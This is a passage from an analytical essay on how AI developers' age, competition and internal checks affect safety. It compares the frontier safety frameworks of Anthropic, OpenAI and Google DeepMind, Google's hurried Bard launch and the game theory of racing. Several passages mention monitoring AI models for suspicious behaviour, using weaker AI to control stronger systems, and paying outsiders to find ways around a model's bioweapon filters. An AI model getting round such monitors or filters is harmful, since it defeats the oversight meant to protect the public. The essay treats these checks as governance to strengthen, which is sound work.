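Raymond Arnold, who works on the online forum LessWrong, applied a similar worry to AI in 2023. Arnold started from a plan, favoured by several AI developers, in which a developer uses today's AI systems to help make the next ones safe. Before running each more capable system, the developer asks whether it is safe enough, and if it isn't, pauses for as long as necessary.

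Much of the debate about this plan is technical, such as whether a weaker system can really help to control a stronger one. Arnold assumed that it could, and asked what the company would need to be like. At every step, an indefinite pause has to be a live option. Arnold thought that most companies could not carry one out, for reasons that have little to do with computer science:

- The warning signs may be subtle, and people are bad at noticing evidence that would force them to abandon a big plan.
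- Projects have momentum. If managers stop one without having other work ready, hundreds of people sit idle and start to worry about their jobs, which puts pressure on the managers to restart.
- Staff who don't believe in the danger will look for ways around the procedures, or meet them on paper only.
- Researchers who disagree with the pause can leave and continue the same work at a competitor.

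A company has to deal with these problems before it needs to stop. It has to decide who can call a pause, what everyone will do during it and what evidence would end it, and hire people who will accept those decisions. Arnold thought this belonged among a developer's top three priorities, and advised new companies to stay small until they had a culture they could trust and a plan for keeping it as they grew.

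To estimate how long the change takes, Arnold looked at organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents, such as nuclear power stations and aircraft carriers, and at hospitals that have tried to copy them. A group of five Iowa hospitals reported a large fall in serious safety failures after about eight years of effort. Arnold knew people who expected extremely powerful AI sooner than that, so a company that waited for clear danger before starting would finish too late.

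The hospital figures are weak evidence, because they come from the hospital group itself and Arnold could not find out exactly what they measured. But Uber's estimate for a much narrower job, four to five years, is roughly similar. Uber's case also suggests a limit to the argument. The company stopped its road tests within a day, so a young organisation can halt quickly after a widely known death. Arnold is concerned with stopping before anyone has been harmed, when colleagues can still dispute the evidence.

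Arnold did not think that more rules would be enough either. A former biological laboratory worker had described staff who did as little for safety as they could get away with, and managers who argued for putting their laboratory in the lowest risk category. An AI developer that decides which capability tier its own model has reached is similarly tempted to choose a low tier. Arnold also accepted that engineers learn to ignore procedures they consider pointless, which is similar to Pennarun's complaint about inspection.

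### Disasters at NASA and Boeing

Old organisations with many checks have had fatal accidents too. NASA was 27 years old when the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Every launch went through several levels of formal review. The evening before *Challenger*'s launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, recommended waiting because the cold might stop the rockets' rubber seals from working. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's management withdrew it. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the officials who made the final decision to launch did not know about the original objection.

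NASA's experience had made matters worse by giving it a reassuring record of safe flights, which a new organisation would not have. The seals had been damaged on earlier flights that ended safely, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan later argued that each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. She called this the normalisation of deviance.

Boeing was more than a century old when two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Software Boeing had added to the plane could repeatedly push the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. In 2020 the US House transportation committee blamed factors including pressure to compete with Airbus and the FAA's practice of letting Boeing employees do much of the work to certify the plane.

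In both cases there was a check, but people who wanted to go ahead could overrule it or carry it out themselves. So neither age nor many layers of approval makes an organisation safe, and simply copying an old company's procedures into a young one may not be enough.

This objection does less damage to the main argument, that missing checks are dangerous. Two famous disasters can't show how often old and new organisations fail, whereas GAO's airline figures, though limited, at least compare rates. Thiokol's engineers also had a chance to object because someone had to ask for their view before the launch. Without any review, their warning might never have reached the managers who ignored it.

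Boeing is harder to explain with Shavell's theory. Before the second crash, investors valued the company at more than $200 billion, so it had a great deal to lose, and it lost much of it. Shavell's model assumes that a company knows how likely an accident is, but Boeing misjudged the risk, and its wealth did not lead it to correct the mistake.

### AI developers now have a great deal to lose

Unlike the startups that Ng describes, the leading AI developers now have customers, revenue and famous names, and a disaster would cost their owners a lot of money. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which of them could survive an unexpected liability of $20 billion, which he takes to be about the most that any company can insure commercially. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it did not fund the research.

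Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay easily, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller startups such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt. It was unclear whether OpenAI could pay. Investors had valued it at $300 billion, but it was losing billions of dollars a year, and most of its worth lay in its staff and software, which victims could not easily turn into cash. Investors might have provided the money or rushed to sell their shares.

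Those figures are from mid-2025, when Trout valued Anthropic at about $60 billion. But a developer worth $1.75 trillion would have a strong financial reason to wait in the example of the $10 billion accident.

The accidents that worry critics most are much larger. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that an AI-enabled attack on infrastructure could do more damage than Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion. It expresses doubt that any AI company could pay for a catastrophe on that scale. This looks too pessimistic for a loss the size of Katrina's, because companies such as Alphabet have net assets of more than $125 billion. The doubt is more plausible for a case in a Noema article, in which an AI system kills a million people. If courts valued each life at $10 million, the damages would come to $10 trillion.

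Waiting could cost more too. Suppose that a delay costs a leading developer $10 billion and cuts the chance of a $10 trillion accident from 1% to 0.5%. The delay prevents $50 billion of expected harm, five times what it costs. But a company worth $1.75 trillion can lose only $1.75 trillion, so the delay saves its owners just $8.75 billion in expected losses, and they do better by shipping. The victims would recover far less than $1.75 trillion, because the shares would collapse after such an accident. Even a very rich company can have "little to lose" if its wealth is small compared with the harm it could do.

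For the largest developers, Trout thinks problems such as overconfidence and the race for market share matter more than an inability to pay. He considers overconfidence common among the founders of young, venture-backed companies. A founder who believes the chance of disaster is one in a million will see no reason to delay, however much the company is worth.

Compulsory insurance would make a company pay for some of the risk in advance, through its premiums. Shavell showed that this works well if the insurer can see how careful the company is. If the insurer cannot, the company has less reason to take care than it had without insurance, because the insurer will pay for the accident.

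## The case that a new company can design better checks than it would inherit

The privacy, marketing, financial and legal reviews that Ng describes mainly protect a large company's own interests. An AI model could pass all four without anyone asking whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

Some people therefore think a young AI company is lucky to have inherited few checks, because it can design its own around the dangers of its technology. Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes some that no older industry could have handed down. For example, once its models can replace its own researchers, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees or models. It also recommends that any developer at that stage have controls that restrict even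 its chief executive.

A new kind of check can still be weak. Its strength depends on what triggers it, who decides, who can overrule the decision and who learns of it.

### Three frameworks side by side

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later. Google DeepMind, which belongs to a much older company, followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The table compares the versions from July 2026 (Anthropic), April 2025 (OpenAI) and February 2025 (Google DeepMind).

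At Anthropic, an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, and a group of outsiders called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from across the company.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a review | A fixed timetable, or a much more capable model | A model that may reach a capability threshold | A test score that gives early warning of a dangerous capability |
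| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Safety and compliance councils in DeepMind and Google |
| Who can overrule them | The board | The board | The framework names nobody |
| Who finds out | The board, the Trust, staff and, with some cuts, the public | A board committee and, through system cards, the public | Governments, if a model poses a serious risk that the company has not controlled |

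### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models. Staff experts draft it and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for the company's plans. They send the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Trust.

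A Risk Report can come out months after the models it covers. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than earlier ones, and within 30 days of concluding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The check before release is the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include approving relevant decisions about development and deployment.

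The board and the Trust normally hear about a Risk Report after the two executives have approved it. But the board and the Trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little danger because competitors' models already pose similar risks. Any developer with a close rival could make that claim, so requiring the extra approval is sensible.

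Anthropic shows the unredacted report to at least 200 employees. Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously if they wish, and can take a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer to a board member. This gives them less power than Toyota's button, because reporting a breach starts an investigation but does not stop the work.

The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out information an outside researcher would need. The Trust can also ask for a review. The reviewers can publish their disagreements, but they can't block a model.

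### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust holds a special class of shares that carries no right to profits but lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. The trustees choose their own successors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, they should have no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan for the Trust to elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. By October 2026 it had four of seven seats, one of them vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

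The Trust's main power is over who runs the company, so no test score or product launch triggers it. If the trustees thought the chief executive was being reckless, they could elect directors willing to appoint a new one. That would take time and cause a crisis, so it is a poor way to delay one model by a month.

It is unclear who can overrule the Trust. Anthropic's seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had earlier objected that stockholders could apparently change or abolish it. A Wall Street Journal article, republished in Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), reports that the Trust can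 block important decisions, but that Anthropic has not disclosed the terms that govern it.

If Mowshowitz is right, the Trust is weakest when the founders and their staff are sure that a release is safe and the trustees are not, which is also when the Trust would matter most.

The Trust has also displaced an inherited check. Because the Trust controls the board, the Nasdaq stock exchange does not require Anthropic to have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. The board has a separate safety and risk committee, and the Trust elected both of its members.

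### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two thresholds based on what a model can do. A model has High capability if it could strengthen existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical capability if it could create entirely new ones.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the release of a model with High capability. A model with Critical capability also needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. This closes part of the gap left by checks that apply only at a public launch.

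OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and can recommend approval, further tests or stronger protection, but the chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision. At Anthropic, the safety officer shares in the decision.

OpenAI's board can reverse the decision. A safety committee of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company can also halt a release, even one the framework allows, under terms OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general in October 2025.

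Setting thresholds in advance partly answers Arnold's worry that people overlook evidence that would force them to stop. If the company has already written down what counts as dangerous, its staff have less room to argue when a model meets that definition. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a model called Astra was the first to meet the Critical threshold, for its ability to find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* acknowledges that the model therefore needed stronger safeguards. But a company can change its thresholds. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the whole framework was under revision.

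### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind's framework lists "critical capability levels", at which a model could do serious harm without extra protection. One level in the 2024 version was the ability to fully automate opportunistic cyberattacks on organisations with weak security. Staff choose test scores that should give warning before a model reaches a level. When a model gets one of these scores, they write a plan for dealing with the risk, and one or more councils approve it.

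If a model has reached a critical level, Google DeepMind does not make it generally available until a governance body accepts the safety case, a written argument that the model is safe enough. In September 2025 the company extended safety cases to some large-scale internal uses.

One of the councils handles trust and compliance for the whole of Google, so an older body now also oversees a new kind of risk. An old company can evidently build checks for new risks while keeping its existing ones. But Google has no equivalent of the Trust, an outside group with a formal say in who runs the company.

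The young companies deserve some credit for publishing their frameworks first. But Google was only a few months behind, and its framework came from DeepMind, a laboratory that began as a startup. DeepMind's founders had asked for an ethics board as part of the sale to Google.

### Publishing rules before they are ready

All three companies published their frameworks before anyone knew how well they would work. Holden Karnofsky (2024) defends this approach in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He was then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research institute. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He has since joined Anthropic.

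Karnofsky begins with how older industries manage risk. American nuclear regulators can quantify the danger of a power station because they study a limited set of accidents, those that damage the reactor core. Nobody can do that for AI and biological weapons, because it is unclear which weapons a model could help with, whom it could help, and by how much. There have been no such attacks to study, and clear evidence may not exist until the dangerous models do.

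Karnofsky thinks rigorous risk management could take decades to develop. Some people would delay AI until risk management is ready, and others would delay regulation and leave AI development unrestricted. He finds both options unattractive, given how long the wait might be.

Karnofsky's alternative is to develop safety rules the way technology companies develop software. A company publishes a rough first version, uses it, notices what goes wrong and improves it. The rules are if-then commitments, in which the company promises to take certain precautions if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. Karnofsky accepts that early versions will be vague and poorly justified. He would rather critics asked how often a company revises its rules and whether it settles the questions it has listed as open.

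By the first of those tests Anthropic has done well, with nine versions of its policy in less than three years.

Software improves quickly because its faults show. If an app crashes, users complain the same day. People get much less feedback on a rule meant to prevent a disaster, because a bad rule and a good one look the same until the disaster happens. If one company's rules leave a 1% chance of catastrophe with each release and another's leave a 0.1% chance, the first company still has an 82% chance of a clean record after 20 releases, and the second has a 98% chance. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of which company has the better rules.

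The feedback that does arrive may be lopsided, because staff notice at once when a rule is inconvenient but may never find out that it was too weak. Anthropic's (2026) version log includes a review of the policy's first year. The company had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests had not used basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. It responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval to six months, so that staff would not rush the tests. The extension may well have been right, but it made the rule easier to meet. One of the two lessons the company drew was that its policies needed more flexibility.

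Revision can tighten the rules too. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust power to request outside reviews and to approve the reviewers.

Karnofsky's method is well suited to checks that can fail safely in a test, where weaknesses can be found without anyone dying. Anthropic pays outsiders to look for ways around the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. It also set a goal of building an internal method that would find at least as many as they do. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes how the company compared its automated system with the outsiders' results between April and September 2026, and declared the goal complete in October.

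A company can't learn from such a test how much risk it should accept, or whether its chief executive would really stop a profitable release. The first real trial of either could be the disaster itself. Karnofsky answers that the realistic alternative to rough rules was no rules. That is a good reason to publish rules early, but not to rely on them before they have been tested.

### Internal audit

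A company can learn whether its staff follow its rules without waiting for an accident. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI developers adopt internal audit, which is standard in banks and listed companies. Internal auditors are employed or contracted by the company. Their head reports directly to the board, and they are separate from the product and safety teams.

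Their work would differ from testing a model. A tester might ask whether a model can write a computer virus. An auditor would ask whether the testers followed the procedure, whether the result reached the people who made the decision, and whether anyone released the model before they had signed. Gomez and colleagues divide the subject matter into three layers:

- **The model:** whether tests of dangerous capabilities reflect how it really behaves, and whether its safeguards hold up under attack.
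- **The systems around it:** who can use an unreleased model, how well the company protects the weights, and whether monitoring leads to action.
- **Governance:** who can approve or override a release, what the board knows, and whether the company keeps its published promises.

Governance audits are the cheapest kind of audit and disturb engineers least, but they can miss what happens in practice. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had a documented list of risks and a policy for handling incidents. It still hadn't fixed a known flaw, which attackers then exploited.

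Deciding how often to audit is harder. Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so a finding could be three models out of date by the next audit. More frequent audits would also take safety staff away from their work. Gomez and colleagues suggest annual audits for stable matters such as who makes decisions, automatic checks for systems that change quickly, and a limited review within six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens.

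The auditors would need to see sensitive material. An outside firm is more independent, but giving it access to a model's weights makes them easier to steal. Gomez and colleagues think the most flexible arrangement is an internal head of audit who can bring in outside specialists. A young company does not have to build all this at once. The British bank Monzo used an outside firm for its internal audit in 2018, then a mix of outside and in-house auditors, and had mostly its own staff by 2024.

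About once a year, Anthropic now commissions an outside review of whether it has followed the main procedures in its policy. This covers part of the governance layer, but the company specifies that the review is about procedure, not results.

The proposal also weakens the case for designing checks from scratch. Internal audit dates from the 1930s, and an AI developer could inherit its most useful feature, a reporting line to the board that bypasses management.

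### Fast decisions with more information

These checks need not slow decisions, if the findings of a well-known study of computer companies apply. For *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (1989), Kathleen Eisenhardt, a management researcher at Stanford, interviewed the top managers of eight microcomputer companies about major decisions, such as whether to launch a new product. The fast teams decided in less than four months, while the slow ones took more than six months and often more than a year.

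Eisenhardt found that the fast teams used more information than the slow ones and considered more options. They followed current figures, such as orders and cash, so they already knew the state of the business when a decision came up. They compared several options at once, while slower teams tended to consider a second only after the first had failed. The fast teams also relied on one or two experienced advisers. If the managers could not agree, the chief executive and the manager most concerned made the choice. The fast companies also tended to perform better.

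A safety review could borrow some of this. Testers could follow a model throughout its training, so that the review is already under way when the model is ready. A company could also prepare a limited release alongside a full one, which would give it an option besides full release and no release.

But eight companies in one industry are a small sample, and the managers may have remembered successful decisions as more orderly than they were. Eisenhardt also judged the decisions by how well the companies did, and the worst likely result was a computer that didn't sell. Nobody can produce a weekly figure for the chance of a catastrophe, as her managers could for sales.

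The fast teams avoided deadlock by letting the chief executive decide after hearing objections, and OpenAI's framework does the same. This is risky in safety review because whoever decides can hear the objections and go ahead anyway, as managers did when engineers objected the night before *Challenger*'s launch.

### Checks written by the people they restrain

Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote the rules meant to restrain them, and their own leaders judge whether a model is safe enough. In October 2024, Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, its Responsible Scaling Officer, so both people making the decision had founded the company and owned part of it. Gomez and colleagues note that outsiders may regard even an independent internal audit team as "marking one's own homework".

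The designers can reply that when Anthropic wrote its first policy, few people outside the leading companies had tested a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, so a wholly independent author might have written worse rules. They can also point to the outsiders they have brought in, such as trustees who own no shares and reviewers who are barred from having a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. Anthropic concedes much of the objection. It writes that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide whether each developer's case for safety is adequate, and it calls its own outside reviews an experiment, because no established organisations do this work.

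Inherited checks are not always independent either, as Boeing's role in certifying the 737 MAX showed. But a bank's managers cannot abolish its audit when it becomes inconvenient, because the law requires one, whereas a company can rewrite its own voluntary policy. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its promise to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* traces that promise back to the first version of the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them. The board has to consult the Trust but does not need its consent.

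## The case that competition matters more than age

Google was 24 years old when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and still 24 when it opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public the following March. In those four months, it set out to speed up its reviews and took risks it had refused for years. People who think competition matters more than age see this as their best evidence. Google had the same founders, most of the same staff and about as much money before and after ChatGPT, so it is hard to explain the change by age, size, wealth or culture. Comparing Google with OpenAI is less useful for this purpose because the companies differ in all four.

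### Google's chatbot before ChatGPT

Google had built a capable chatbot well before OpenAI did. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, traces it to a side project by an engineer, Daniel De Freitas. Google described the chatbot, then called Meena, in a 2020 research paper. The team wanted to release it at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. According to a former product manager, Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

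Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer (the design behind modern language models), joined the project, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA. He and De Freitas tried to get it into Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users. Executives allowed experiments but no public demonstration, and the two men left in late 2021 to found their own company. Google considered a release again in May 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer Google later fired, said the company dropped the idea after his claim that LaMDA was sentient caused controversy among staff. That August, Google let the public try LaMDA, but only in a few structured scenarios.

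Google's leaders were still defending this caution in December 2022, after ChatGPT became popular. When employees asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed an opportunity, the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the head of AI, Jeff Dean, replied that a chatbot's mistakes could damage people's trust in Google's other products, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*. Entrepreneur reports that Dean said the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup". This closely matches Ng's account of large companies. Most of the $283 billion in revenue that Google's parent company earned in 2022 came from search advertising, which depends on people trusting the results.

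### From "code red" to Bard

That same month, Google declared a "code red". 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned* reports that Pichai moved staff from various departments to work on new AI products.

In January 2023 the New York Times reported on an internal presentation about how Google planned to approve AI products faster. A fast-track process called the Green Lane would push the employees who check AI for fairness and ethical problems to approve it sooner, and teams developing AI would find ways to conduct their own reviews. Google would also "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take, a phrase that ITPro's *Google’s latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered* also quotes. Altman wrote on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and said that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful.

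*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation republished in Insurance Journal, gives the fullest account of what happened to Google's reviewers. It draws on internal documents and on 18 current and former workers. Google scored each product in several categories to show whether it was ready for release. In December 2022, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the reviewers that they might have to compromise. Products still had to score 100% on child safety, but she suggested that 80% or 85% might be enough on fairness, which meant reducing bias.

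In February an employee wrote on an internal message board that Bard was "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 colleagues saw the message. In a risk evaluation submitted in March, members of Gennai's team concluded that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled them. Gennai said the decision was not hers alone. She said she added to the list of risks and sent it to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

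In both accounts, the review took place and its unwelcome conclusion did not stop the launch. In Gennai's version, the review had some influence, because the leaders who read it attached conditions. Some employees also told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

The new attitude lasted. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, later told staff that the company would not hold back AI features because of "occasional problems", as Search Engine Land's *Head of Google Search* reports. She said it would keep testing extensively and respond quickly when something went wrong.

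### Why Google had waited

Google's reasons for waiting came up in court in 2023, when the US Department of Justice accused it of illegally protecting its monopoly in search. *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* (Alba and Nylen, 2023) covers both sides' explanations. Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google senior vice president, testified that it was "not quite yet responsible" to release the technology, because chatbots stated falsehoods and produced offensive text. The department argued that Google had held back for fear of losing its monopoly, and cited its quick response to Microsoft as proof that it could have moved sooner.

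In 2024, the court ruled that Google had maintained its monopolies through exclusive distribution agreements, according to its later summary (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). That finding does not establish why Google had held back its chatbot.

Competition is central to both explanations. If Raghavan was right, Google set aside its concern for the public once a rival appeared, whereas if the department was right, Google was slow because it had no serious rival. Google's age explains little in either case, except that an older company has had more time to build a monopoly.

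Google's internal checks may have contributed less to its caution than outsiders assumed. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, with exceptions for sensitive subjects and for Google's cloud business. Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's ethical AI team until the company forced her out in 2020, said that people who warned of harm had never had much power. She thought Google had held back because it lacked a business reason to risk its reputation. If she was right, executives' judgement had kept LaMDA from the public. They could change their minds in a few weeks, whereas a requirement they could not waive would have been harder to change.

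ChatGPT may also have changed Google's behaviour by showing that millions of people would use a chatbot that made mistakes. This gave Google's leaders reason to think the risk to its reputation was smaller than they had feared. Employees told Bloomberg that the leaders expected the public to forgive a faulty product if Google called it an "experiment". A company with no competitors could have learned the same lesson, but it would have had little reason to announce a chatbot the day before Microsoft presented one, as Google did with Bard on 6 February 2023.

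### Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft was 47 years old at the time, so by age alone it should have been more cautious than Google. It had also had a famous failure in 2016, when users prompted its chatbot Tay to produce racist messages and Microsoft withdrew it less than a day after launch.

Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, which reprints a New York Times article, reports that ethicists and other employees at Microsoft wrote that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken people's critical thinking. This was about ten months before two Google reviewers tried to stop Bard. Microsoft went ahead in February 2023 and added a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said at the launch that "the race starts today".

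Users soon reported inaccurate and sometimes disturbing replies, and within the month Microsoft limited the length of conversations. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's own servers, so the launch was largely the kind of reversible decision that defenders of speed have in mind.

Microsoft's position in the market explains its boldness better than its age does. The Justice Department said that Google collected 16 times as much search data as its nearest competitor. Because Bing's share was small, Microsoft had much less to lose in search than Google did, so its incentives in that market were something like those of Ng's startup, even though Microsoft was a very old company.

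Meta, then 18 years old, is a weaker example of the same change. Three months before ChatGPT, it released a chatbot called Blenderbot, which changed the subject if a user asked about religion. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said people found it boring "because it was made safe". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), a republished Washington Post report, says that after ChatGPT's success Meta employees circulated memos urging the company to approve AI products faster. The memos don't show that the company decided to do so, and a Meta research director replied that the priority was still to make the right decisions.

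### Why companies hurry when both would rather wait

A simple example shows how two companies can both cut their testing short even though each would prefer that neither did. Suppose companies A and B have similar chatbots, and each can release after two months of tests or after six. If they release at the same time, they earn $5 billion each. If one releases first, it earns $8 billion and the other earns $1 billion. A company that tests for only two months is more likely to have an expensive failure, which costs it $2 billion on average. Their expected profits, in billions of dollars, are:

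| | B tests for six months | B tests for two months |
|---|---|---|
| A tests for six months | A: 5, B: 5 | A: 1, B: 6 |
| A tests for two months | A: 6, B: 1 | A: 3, B: 3 |

If B tests for six months, A earns $6 billion by releasing early and $5 billion by waiting. If B tests for two months, A earns $3 billion by releasing early and $1 billion by waiting. A therefore does better by releasing early whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both release early and earn $3 billion each, although they would have earned $5 billion each if both had waited. The table leaves out any harm to outsiders.

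The result changes if A is a year ahead. A will then be first whichever tests it chooses, so it earns $8 billion with the long tests and $6 billion with the short ones. B will be second either way, so hurrying would only add to its risk. Both therefore test for six months.

Google may have believed it was in this position before November 2022. Many observers thought Google and Meta had unreleased systems at least as good as ChatGPT, according to Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty*. Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI business, has since called Google's LaMDA "ChatGPT before ChatGPT" in an interview reported in ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*.

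But a cautious leader may find it hard to stay ahead. De Freitas and Shazeer left because Google would not release their chatbot, which is what Arnold feared would happen at a company that paused. Other former Google researchers founded or joined Cohere, Adept and Inflection AI. Google's restraint helped create competitors, because each departure took knowledge to a company with less reason to wait.

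The companies could also escape the race if each could check that the other was still testing. A might then promise to wait for as long as B waits, and to release at once if B does not. In the table, B earns $6 billion instead of $5 billion by breaking such an agreement. If A can detect the breach and respond quickly enough to reduce B's profits by more than that $1 billion gain, B does better by keeping the agreement. An agreed delay therefore depends on how soon each company would find out that the other had cheated. Cheating is difficult to detect with AI, because a company can finish its tests and prepare a launch without anyone outside noticing.

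### How review loses its force

The example treats a company as if one person chose how long to test. In a real company, people who want to launch have to overcome objections from reviewers. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft to find out how reviewers lose these disputes. He uses "ethics suppression" to mean that ethical oversight formally exists but has little effect on decisions. He distinguishes this from "ethics washing", where a company adopts principles mainly for show. A company can sincerely hold its principles and still stop acting on them when it is in a hurry.

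Frimpong proposes five mechanisms, and the reports about Google offer a possible illustration of each:

- **Reduced escalation capacity.** Reviewers can give advice but cannot delay or change a launch. Gennai's team judged that Bard was not ready, and Google launched it.
- **Temporal compression.** Shorter development cycles leave less time for tests and discussion, so review becomes a formality. The Green Lane was a plan to shorten review.
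- **Strategic prioritisation.** Managers put speed and market position first. Google staff responsible for safety and ethics told Bloomberg that they had instructions not to get in the way of new AI tools.
- **Organisational fragmentation.** Many departments share responsibility for oversight, and it is unclear which of them is accountable. Google separated the teams working on new AI features, so ordinary employees found it hard to see the whole picture.
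- **Visibility without authority.** The company advertises its commitment to ethics but gives the people in charge of it little power. Google pledged in 2021 to double its AI ethics team, then laid off at least three members of its responsible AI team in January 2023.

The list is useful because it separates problems that need different remedies. A veto would help reviewers who can only advise, but not reviewers who have only two days to read the evidence. Frimpong suggests minimum testing periods and scheduled pauses for those short of time.

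The study is weak evidence that competition causes these problems. Frimpong chose companies that faced strong competition and had already had public disputes over AI governance. Such cases can show how the problems develop, but not how much competition contributes to them. To measure that, he would also have needed companies that faced little competition, and companies whose reviewers had kept their power under pressure.

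Frimpong relied on public documents and press reports, and he coded them alone. He acknowledges that another researcher might have stressed different events, and that such sources do not show what a company decided in private. The sources also probably include more failed reviews than successful ones, because an employee whose objection stopped a launch has little reason to call a journalist.

Frimpong's conclusion about age rests mostly on Microsoft, which had established review processes before the chatbot boom. He says its case shows that mature governance does not remove the risk of ethics suppression. But he found less visible conflict at Microsoft than at Google or OpenAI, and he argues mainly that the company was exposed to the same pressure. The internal warnings that the New York Times described are better evidence, though even they do not show how Microsoft's reviewers dealt with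 the concerns.

### A young company can set the pace for everyone

Those who stress age can fairly reply that Google sped up because of ChatGPT, which came from a seven-year-old company with less to lose. A Google employee told the Washington Post that people saw OpenAI as newer and as having "fewer sins to pay for", so it could "get away with this for now". On this view, both age and competition matter, because a young company with few checks moves first and competition then forces older companies to follow.

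Suppose both companies in the chatbot example are old and famous, so that a failure after short tests costs each an average of $3.5 billion instead of $2 billion. If B waits, A now earns $4.5 billion by releasing early and $5 billion by waiting, so A waits too. Two such companies could go on testing for six months without any agreement, as long as each expected the other to do the same.

If B is instead a startup that loses only $2 billion from a failure, it does better by releasing early whatever A does. Once B releases early, A earns $1 billion if it waits and $1.5 billion if it hurries, so it hurries, even though it is no younger and its failures cost as much as before. This is roughly what seems to have happened at Google. Someone who studied only Google would attribute the whole change to competition and miss that it began with a competitor that had less to lose.

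If that is right, the number of checks at the average company matters less than the number at the boldest company that can build a competitive product. Even OpenAI has lost attention to a bolder company. It released its image generator DALL-E 2 with safeguards against abuse, and a smaller rival then offered Stable Diffusion, which had far fewer limits.

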